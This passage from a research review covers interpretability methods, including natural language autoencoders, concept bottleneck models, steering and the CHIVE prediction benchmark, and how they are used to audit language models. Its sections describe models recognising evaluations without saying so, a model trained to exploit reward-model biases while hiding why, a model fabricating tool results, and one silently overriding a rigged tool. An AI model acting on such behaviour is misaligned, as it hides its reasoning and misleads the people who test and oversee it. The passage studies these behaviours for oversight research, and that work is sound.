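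The evidence doesn't support Šekrst and Geld's further proposal to treat the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the probability of error for the rest. Claims about processing are harder to verify, but that doesn't make them false more often, and Šekrst and Geld concede that nothing guarantees equal rates. An activation might represent a plan clearly while holding almost nothing about a name from the opening line. Denamganaï leaves open both this possibility and its opposite. A 76% error rate on claims about the input is a good reason to distrust an untested claim about a plan, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often such claims are wrong.

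## Changing the text or the state to see whether the other follows

An experimenter can test a claim about a model's plans or beliefs by changing one thing and watching what else changes. Reading the model's input can't settle such a claim. In a CBM, the experimenter can correct a concept score and see whether the label improves. With an NLA, they can edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, or change the model's state and see whether the explanation changes to match.

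### Correcting a concept

In a concept intervention, a person corrects a concept score and reruns the label predictor. If a model uses its concepts as the annotators do, its labels should become more accurate as people correct more scores.

When a concept's score leaks information about the label, correcting the score can make the prediction worse. Suppose 100 patients have bone spurs, 60 with mild arthritis and 40 with severe arthritis. Through joint training, the model has learned to score the spurs at 0.6 in mild cases and 0.9 in severe ones, and its label predictor classifies anything above 0.75 as severe. If a radiologist who can see the spurs corrects every score to the true value of 1, the predictor classifies all 100 cases as severe and gets the 60 mild ones wrong.

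| Patients | Score before | Label before | Score after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mild cases | 0.6 | Mild | 1 | Severe |
| 40 severe cases | 0.9 | Severe | 1 | Severe |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, although every correction was right. Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the presence of a spur can't separate these patients. Even a label predictor trained on the true values would label them all mild and be right 60% of the time. Parisini and colleagues therefore define an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given those concepts. Here it is 60 − 40, or 20 percentage points. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, a CBM trained with weak concept supervision scored 67 points, even though it predicted every concept and label correctly.

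Models that pass on logits raise a further problem, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that this fix is ad hoc and has no basis in probability theory. In the radiologist example, the 95th percentile of the scores is 0.9, so the mild cases would still come out as severe.

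Almudévar and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as people correct more concepts, starting with those the model predicts least confidently. On some image datasets, correcting several concepts made ordinary CBMs less accurate. Models trained with the researchers' penalty on extra information responded best to corrections when the penalty was weak or moderate. On a set of animal photographs where every design had kept little extra information, all of them responded about equally well, which fits the idea that leakage makes models respond poorly to corrections.

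A fall in accuracy is good evidence of leakage, but a rise doesn't rule it out. For example, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier, chose 22 neurons near its output, and assigned each to an attribute. Training only penalised wrong labels when the neurons were set to the true attribute values, and didn't reward the neurons for detecting their attributes. Afterwards, the classifier's labels improved as Espinosa Zarlenga supplied more true values. The neurons had also come to match their attributes, though loosely. A neuron scored a random bird with the attribute above a random bird without it about 81% of the time, compared with 94% for a proper CBM.

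That classifier responded to corrections because it had been trained to, even though most of its information bypassed the 22 neurons. A successful correction shows what a model does with a concept once somebody supplies it, but is weaker evidence of what the model relied on before. The same problem arises when researchers edit explanations.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Editing an NLA's explanation has no direct effect on the target model, whose computation doesn't pass through the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this by turning the edit into a steering vector:

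1. Explain an activation h, which gives a text z.
2. Edit the text to get z′.
3. Give both texts to the reconstructor, R, and take the difference: Δ = R(z′) − R(z).
4. Rescale the difference and add it to the original activation: h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at α = 0.5 the vector is half as long. Because we use a difference, errors common to both reconstructions cancel out, and information missing from the text stays in h.

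Their first test used a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentions a rabbit many times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered only at the line-break token. At α = 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

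They report that the edit succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't give the model a coherent alternative plan.

A more demanding version replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, rescaled to the activation's original length. At that position and layer, the model then has only what the text conveyed. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that on Opus the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may only partly survive reconstruction. In any of these cases, the explanation could be right that Opus was planning to write "rabbit", even if the activation it describes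 played only a small part in the plan.

In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contains a small function that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number. Without the system prompt, Opus always gives an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. Explanations at the function's closing bracket state that even numbers earn a reward.

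The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of that token, averaged the five differences, and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with fresh explanations. Odd answers increased more than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't name an odd number, so the vector can't have worked by promoting the words of the answer.

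The result is fragile. How often Opus answers with an even number depends heavily on the size of the reward in the prompt and on small numerical differences in how the model runs. The original behaviour didn't appear when the researchers tried the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

Another problem is that the user had asked for an odd number. A model that had lost track of the reward would simply follow that request, so the vector may have cancelled the reward information without conveying any penalty. A random vector doesn't control for this, because it isn't aimed at the reward. It would help to have the user ask for any number, odd or even. A model that expected a penalty for even numbers would then have a reason to choose an odd one, while a model that had only lost the reward information would not.

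### Opposite edits at the same place

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a better-controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models often interrupt a solution to check it, in a paragraph that starts with a word like "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA for the model and used it to explain activations at paragraph breaks. The last part of each explanation predicts the text to come, and Vitenko replaced only that part. One replacement predicted that the solution would continue with a sentence starting "Therefore", and the other predicted the words "Wait, let me double-check that."

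Each edit produced a vector a quarter as long as the activation, and Vitenko added this vector once. The table shows how often the next paragraph then opened with an expression of doubt.

| Added at the paragraph break | Where the model had carried on | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
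| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The two edits were applied at the same strength and in the same places, so the gap between 35.1% and 6.5% must come from their content. This is the clearest evidence so far that an edited explanation can move a model in the direction its words suggest. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show that meaning mattered.

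The worry about "mouse" applies here too, because one replacement contains "Wait" and Vitenko counted paragraphs that open with words like "Wait". The effect also didn't always follow the text when Vitenko combined edits. Vitenko averaged the continuation edits from 35 points in a single solution to get one fixed direction. This direction shortened the model's output by 45.8% on a standard set of school maths problems and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Reversing it made the model express more doubt, as expected, but a direction built from the doubt edit did not.

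### What a successful edit shows

A steering result like Vitenko's could mean that the explanation correctly described the state and that editing the explanation changed the state accordingly. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector only carries the content of the edit. Opus might respond to the "penalty" vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that something at that position influences the choice of number, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, because the same vector could affect any of these.

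The weaker reading is hard to dismiss, because text can produce working steering vectors when there is no activation to explain. HyperSteer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name as the closest precedent for their reconstructor, uses a language model trained to turn written prompts directly into steering vectors. A reconstructor that has learned where "mouse" lies in activation space could also produce a working steering vector, even if the original explanation was wrong about the rabbit.

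Vitenko's experiment adds to this doubt. The NLA had an FVE of only 0.30 on the model's reasoning, compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats, and one of its explanations quoted a sentence the model never wrote. Steering still worked, so it evidently doesn't need an accurate or nearly complete explanation. Vitenko acknowledges not testing whether the explanations were needed at all, or whether handwritten text would have worked as well.

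Four controls would narrow down what a successful edit means:

- A random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Any push of that size might break a fragile behaviour like the even numbers.
- An edit that keeps the meaning, such as "bunny" for "rabbit", should leave the rhyme alone. If the rhyme changes as much as it did with "mouse", the effect doesn't depend on what the text means.
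- An edit to an irrelevant claim tests whether the effect is specific. The explanation of the poem also mentioned a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt, and turning it into a red coat shouldn't produce a mouse.
- The same edit in a text written without access to the activation tests the weaker reading directly. If a stock description of a poem about a rabbit works just as well, the success says nothing about the NLA's explanation.

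The rescaling in step 4 complicates the second and third controls. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives every edit the same strength, however little it changed the reconstruction. Denamganaï measured a 1.6-degree turn after changing one token, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.028 times the vector's length. Steering at α = 0.5 would magnify that shift about 18 times. A harmless rewording could then change the model's behaviour simply because the formula amplified it. The length of Δ before rescaling should therefore be reported with the result.

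Šekrst and Geld propose making edit-and-steer a routine check. An auditor would edit a single clause and mark it as unverified if the reconstruction doesn't change. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor would steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what one would expect from the clause. This takes little work and would catch many empty claims. Most specific clauses in the released Qwen NLA would probably fail at the first step, because reversing a single claim there rarely changes the reconstruction measurably. A clause that passed both steps would still be open to the weaker reading, unless the auditor also steered with text that didn't come from the verbalizer.

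### Changing the state and reading the explanation

In the reverse experiment, researchers change the state and check whether the verbalizer's explanation changes to match. This avoids the weaker reading, because nobody edits the explanation. The simplest version adds a known concept to the state. Bazzani and Mossing built steering vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of contrasting passages, and added them to Qwen's activations while the model read 48 ordinary web documents. A judge model then checked whether the NLA's explanations named the concept. The researchers dropped xylophones from the list because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. If a vector has no effect on the model, an explanation that omits its concept may be correct.

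The planted vectors were as long as a typical activation, so the test shows whether a verbalizer detects a very prominent signal. The state that auditors most want to detect is probably fainter, and nobody can plant it with confidence.

### Does Claude know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Developers mostly look for it in what models write, which may miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after a conversation, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of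 the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but didn't say so. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had a model grade whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

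Counting a transcript as aware if any of its explanations mentions a test magnifies small rates. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware; at one in a hundred, about 40% would. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point and call the 50-token rule arbitrary.

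The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude as a coding assistant, the measure flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as an approximate noise level. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote anything about being tested. But with only 50 coding transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use.

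The blackmail test was the only one where Opus wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. It was also the only one where the NLA detected less awareness than Opus had expressed, so a low NLA reading is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

The second manipulation was steering Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations, steering towards testing raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it. This held even for two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model never wrote about being tested. On six of nine separate alignment tests, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested before steering. On the other three, the NLA measure fell along with the model's written remarks about being tested, and stronger steering lowered both further.

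The vectors were added at every layer, so they were also in the NLA's input. The verbalizer may have just described the added vector, as it would a planted concept. The drop in written remarks is better evidence that steering changed something the model itself uses.

In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic and left the system prompts unchanged. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab and wanted to know which compound they had made. Awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

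### Suspecting a test or recognising a format

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but they object that it may track artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting rather than be a belief that the model is being tested. The steering vectors could affect even such a state if the representations of "this is a test" and "this looks like a test" overlap.

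The study's own grading gives the objection some support. One explanation counted as showing awareness of being tested reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known programming benchmark. A model could recognise that benchmark's style without considering whether it was being tested. Rewriting the chemistry question also removed its exam wording and lettered options, so the format changed along with any reason to suspect a test.

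Work on probes suggests this risk is real. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and warns that an accurate probe may be responding to the layout of benchmark prompts rather than to the model's situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from Devbunova. Probes trained only to separate benchmarks from chats mostly track format, but training on paired prompts that vary format and context separately recovers a genuine signal about context.

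An NLA study could use the same approach, with four conditions instead of two. The table shows where each kind of state should be active.

| Condition | A state that tracks format | A state that tracks being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question, model thinks it is a test | Active | Active |
| Exam-style question, model thinks it is ordinary use | Active | Inactive |
| Casual question, model thinks it is a test | Inactive | Active |
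| Casual question, model thinks it is ordinary use | Inactive | Inactive |

Comparing evaluations with ordinary traffic, or original prompts with realistic rewrites, mostly compares the first and last rows, where the two kinds of state behave alike. The middle rows would distinguish the two kinds, but it is hard to know what the model thinks in those rows.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models called X100, which put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for whether the model believes each prompt is an evaluation. They ran the model with a system prompt identifying it as an X100 model, sometimes followed by a statement about its situation. The table shows how often the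 sign appeared for exam questions (MMLU), harmful requests from a safety test (HarmBench) and real user conversations (WildChat).

| Statement in the system prompt | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

When the prompt doesn't say whether the model is in an evaluation or in deployment, the exam format almost completely determines whether the sign appears. But the sign nearly disappears from the same exam questions once the prompt rules out an evaluation, so it doesn't track format alone. Telling the model that it is in deployment changes much less, and Donnelly and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be in deployment and still face an evaluation. The sign isn't a perfect label for belief, since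 the model may just be applying a rule about the sign to a sentence in its prompt, but it does at least provide cases where the model's recognition of an evaluation doesn't match the format.

The labels also show that "evaluation awareness" covers at least two kinds of remark. The original Qwen model sometimes says that a prompt looks like a test question, and sometimes that a request seems designed to trick it. The sign tends to appear on prompts of the first kind (a rank correlation of 0.42) and slightly less often than usual on prompts of the second (−0.09). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure counts both, since it includes explanations that name a benchmark and explanations that mention a suspected safety test. Reporting them separately would be a simple improvement, because suspicion of a trick is more worrying for anyone relying on a safety test.

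Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using tools built on the original Qwen model. They measured how often a tool scored a random prompt with the sign above a random prompt without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the position just before the model starts to reason, the best probe had a median of 0.66 over four datasets, and the best Activation Oracle setting had 0.63. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, did best with 0.72. None was reliable on all four datasets. Steering also had a much weaker effect than words. A vector pointing towards deployment lowered the rate of the sign on MMLU only from 99.7% to 90.6%, whereas the sentence ruling out an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a steering vector adjusts the model's belief.

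The comparison didn't include NLAs, and adding one would be a good way to run the separating experiment. The researchers would have planted the answer themselves, as in audits of models with hidden aims. They would mainly need to compare the explanations for MMLU questions with no statement to those for the same questions with the statement that this is not an evaluation. If the explanations describe a test equally often in both cases, they reflect the format. If the descriptions disappear when the statement is added, the format can't explain them.

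A verbalizer might also recover the statement from the activation and repeat it, so the grader would have to distinguish "this is an evaluation" from "this is not an evaluation". It would be safer to convey the situation indirectly, for instance by having the user say that the question is from homework due the next day. The last step would be to edit the explanation so that it describes a pupil's homework instead of a test, and steer the model with the difference. Suppose the sign that the model thinks it is being tested disappeared, its answer to the exam question stayed the same, and neither a random vector nor a stock text about homework had that effect. Then the model would be using the state that the explanation describes to decide whether it is being tested.

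## Using explanations to predict behaviour and find its causes

Editing an explanation or a model's state tests one claim at a time, and someone has to design each experiment. A broader test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when its input changes. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability, and Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a good explanation should have it.

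Suppose an explanation attributes a model's coding mistake to misleading parameter names. Anyone can test this by renaming the parameters and seeing whether the mistake goes away, without knowing what happened inside the model. But an explanation could pass this test by describing only a pattern in the model's behaviour, not the computation behind it.

### A misread function

Earlier tests of this kind mostly planted a hint in the prompt, so the researchers knew the likely cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours that arise in ordinary use. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

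1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and uses the same question to measure how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments per behaviour.
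4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds down, and adds its second argument. So `randomNum(10, 2)` adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, which gives a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly claimed that the function returns values from 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't.

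Karvonen and colleagues use measured outcomes as ground truth rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims that fall in between. Renaming the parameters lowered the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true.

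The gap between 15 and 50 points allows for sampling noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 answers to the same prompt has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 15 points could easily be chance, while one of 50 almost certainly isn't. The false claims are also plausible, because each is a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

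The researchers then removed claims with vague causes, edits that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No gain over reading the transcript

To test the explainers, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They then repeated this, allowing Opus up to five calls to one of three tools. Opus could ask an Activation Oracle a question about any segment of the transcript. With the other two tools, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and read an NLA's explanations or an SAE's most active features at those tokens. It couldn't edit prompts or steer the model, because that would amount to running the experiment.

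The table gives the results for Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. Each score is how often the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With Activation Oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
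| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Opus also gained nothing from the tools on Qwen3-8B. The researchers saw no gain from varying the number of calls and tokens, from having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, or from giving the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token at once for short transcripts.

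The predictors did take the tools' output into account. The NLA's explanations changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of those changes were to "this edit has no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The explanations made Opus more sceptical of both kinds of claim, but no better at telling them apart.

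A likely reason is that the explanations rarely connect a cause to an effect. Most of them covered both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Including explanations of every token in the transcript raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001.

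In one of the failures, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of a channel named "xqc". It had copied that name from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt, and the behaviour stopped when the agent changed the default. The NLA's explanations at "xqc" were about giving examples of famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. The explanations may have been right about the activation, since xqc is a famous streamer, but they didn't include the reason Gemma used the name.

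An omission from an NLA's explanations has also helped predict behaviour. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to guess whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the explanations mentioned that MiniLM can't generate text, so the predictor correctly guessed that Gemma wouldn't change it.

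This is the most direct test so far of whether activation explainers help people understand ordinary behaviour, and the result is clearly negative for current tools. But it covers only two fairly small open models. The NLA for Gemma-3-27B is one of those in which Lek and colleagues found about three quarters of the claims unsupported or contradicted, so a more accurate NLA might do better. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

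### Whether a hint caused a wrong answer

Bazzani and Mossing asked a similar question in a simpler setting. They gave Qwen3-8B sets of 31 multiple-choice questions. In each set, a black square marked the correct option for the first 30 questions and a wrong option for the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had influenced the answer. They concluded that it had if Qwen now answered correctly, and that it hadn't if Qwen gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge read an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the square had influenced Qwen.

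Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to test whether explanations reveal if the squares mark correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing's version requires explanations to reveal a fact about what Qwen would have done with a different prompt.

Scores on this test rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Changes to the training recipe that helped on most other tests made no difference on this one. Citing the CHIVE results, Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactuals and that the explanations may already convey all of it.

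That would make some sense, because a model answering a question has to compute an answer from the prompt it has, and has no obvious need to work out what it would have said to a different one. Another experiment with CHIVE fits this idea. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on thousands of claims about one of the two models, then tested both on new claims about it. A model trained on claims about itself did no better than the other model trained on the same claims. If models could easily draw on internal information about their own counterfactual behaviour, the one predicting itself should have had an advantage.

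The evidence against the suggestion comes from Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, which tested released NLAs for a Qwen and a Gemma model. Each model answered opinion questions with and without some pressure, such as a sentence reporting that most people in a survey had chosen option C. A simple classifier based on the words of the explanation identified the model's answer almost perfectly. On the survey-style questions, however, it was barely better than chance at detecting whether the model had switched to the suggested option (0.58 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). A linear probe on the same activations reached 0.859 when the pressure was a claim about what most people chose. Sood concludes that the information was in the activation and the verbalizer left it out.

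The labels may explain much of that 0.859, however. A trial can count as swayed only if the model ends up choosing the suggested option. A probe that detected nothing more than a match between the answer and the suggestion would therefore do well, even with no information about what the model would otherwise have said. As a rough calculation, suppose each question has four options and the prompt suggests each of them equally often. In 25% of trials, the suggestion is then what the model would have chosen anyway. This kind of pressure swayed Qwen in 23% of trials, so in the remaining 52% the answer doesn't match the suggestion. A perfect match detector would beat those 52% and tie with the 25%:

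(52 + 0.5 × 25) / 77 ≈ 0.84

That is almost the probe's score. A classifier that counts words would also struggle to compare the suggested option with the chosen one, even if the explanation named both. So the gap between the probe's score and the text's doesn't establish that the activation contained counterfactual information. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem in their hint tests by using only cases where the answer agrees with the hint. Running Sood's probe on such cases would be more informative.

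Sood also found that judge models can miss obvious signals. Sood planted an unusual word in every explanation from a swayed trial and in none of the others, then asked a judge to pick the swayed one from each pair. The judge was right 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. This is reason for some caution about the 0.6% figure. Karvonen and colleagues hand-checked the statements their judge had flagged, which would catch false alarms but not statements the judge had overlooked. The prediction scores don't have this weakness, because they come from measured behaviour.

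An influence can be present in the activations and still be hard to detect from a single run. In the experiment on moral conflicts by Im and colleagues, the user's suggestion lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search of 500 responses found 113 that acknowledged the suggestion. The researchers could trace part of the influence to particular tokens because they could swap activations between runs with and without the suggestion. An NLA explanation describes one run, with no second run for comparison.

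### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

NLAs have done better in audits, where an investigator tries to find out what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant trained to exploit reward-model biases. The invented study in its training data lists 52 biases, and further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. Some of the biases are fairly harmless, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but others are more serious, such as avoiding recommending a doctor.

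The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different sets of tools. It won if it established in its final report that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

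In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations of its response and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. SAEs didn't help because they showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the concept that tied them together. Both tools were trained only on generic data, whereas the SAE that enabled auditors to succeed in earlier work was trained on documents about the invented study.

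The NLA also raised the win rate when the agent could search all of the model's training data. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents, the agent found them almost immediately and the NLA did not help.

An auditor that finds the cause in 12% to 15% of its runs still fails in at least 85% of them. If runs were independent, ten of them would have roughly a three in four chance of finding the cause at least once, but in a real audit someone would still have to tell the correct report from the others. The researchers also changed the grading rules they had inherited to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change is reasonable because the old rules were designed around evidence from training data, but it probably helps an auditor with an NLA more than one without.

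The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. This fits the CHIVE result. An auditor who knows that the model exploits reward-model biases has a good general explanation of its behaviour, but still can't predict that it will avoid recommending a doctor.

### Two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 dealt with problems that nobody had planted. In several conversations, an early version replied to English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five such conversations, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka,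 but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The model seemed to have inferred the user's real native language from little evidence. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is a good result because the explanations led to a claim that people could check without the NLA. The search shows that the faulty data existed, and retraining the model without it would directly test whether it caused the switching.

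In the other case, the user asked Opus to compute a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the question, and they contributed more to its answer than the feature for the tool's result did.

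The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graphs support the account of how Opus got 491, but they don't test this interpretation of the references to deception.

### Why both sets of results can hold

Karvonen and colleagues think the main difference is between implanted and natural behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a trace that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as repeated mentions of reward models in explanations of an omelette recipe, or a secret word that keeps turning up. The auditor only has to notice something that appears nowhere in the prompt. With `randomNum`, anyone can see the words "max" and "min", but the predictor needs to know that they caused the error, and the explanations almost never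 include that link.

Whether the transcript lacks the useful information may matter more than whether somebody implanted the behaviour. Nobody meant to teach Opus to switch languages, yet "Russian" stood out in the explanations just as a secret word would. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some explanations of the made-up text contained phrases such as "mock license records". The same test raised false alarms on only about 1% of honest transcripts. Qwen's fabrication was natural behaviour, and the explanations revealed something that its answer didn't, although the results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs.

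The two sets of results also involve different tasks. In the audits, auditors mostly used the NLA to suggest an explanation, which they then confirmed with other methods. CHIVE gives the predictor the hypothesis and tests whether the tool can help confirm or reject it. A tool could be useful for suggesting explanations without being any help in testing them.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt the NLA was needed for the first job either. They took four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the two from the Opus audit, and wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause. Then they asked two older Claude models, trained before that paper appeared, for their five best guesses at the cause.

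| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.1: cause in first three guesses | Claude Opus 4.5: cause in first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Switching languages | 10 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting a tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer after working out the right one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

So an auditor could probably have thought of these causes without reading any activations. But the researchers who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and may have picked out details that pointed to them. The comparison also starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed and summarised. Karvonen and colleagues agree that explanations could still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for oddities, or investigating a model when nobody knows what the problem is.

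### How developers use these readings before release

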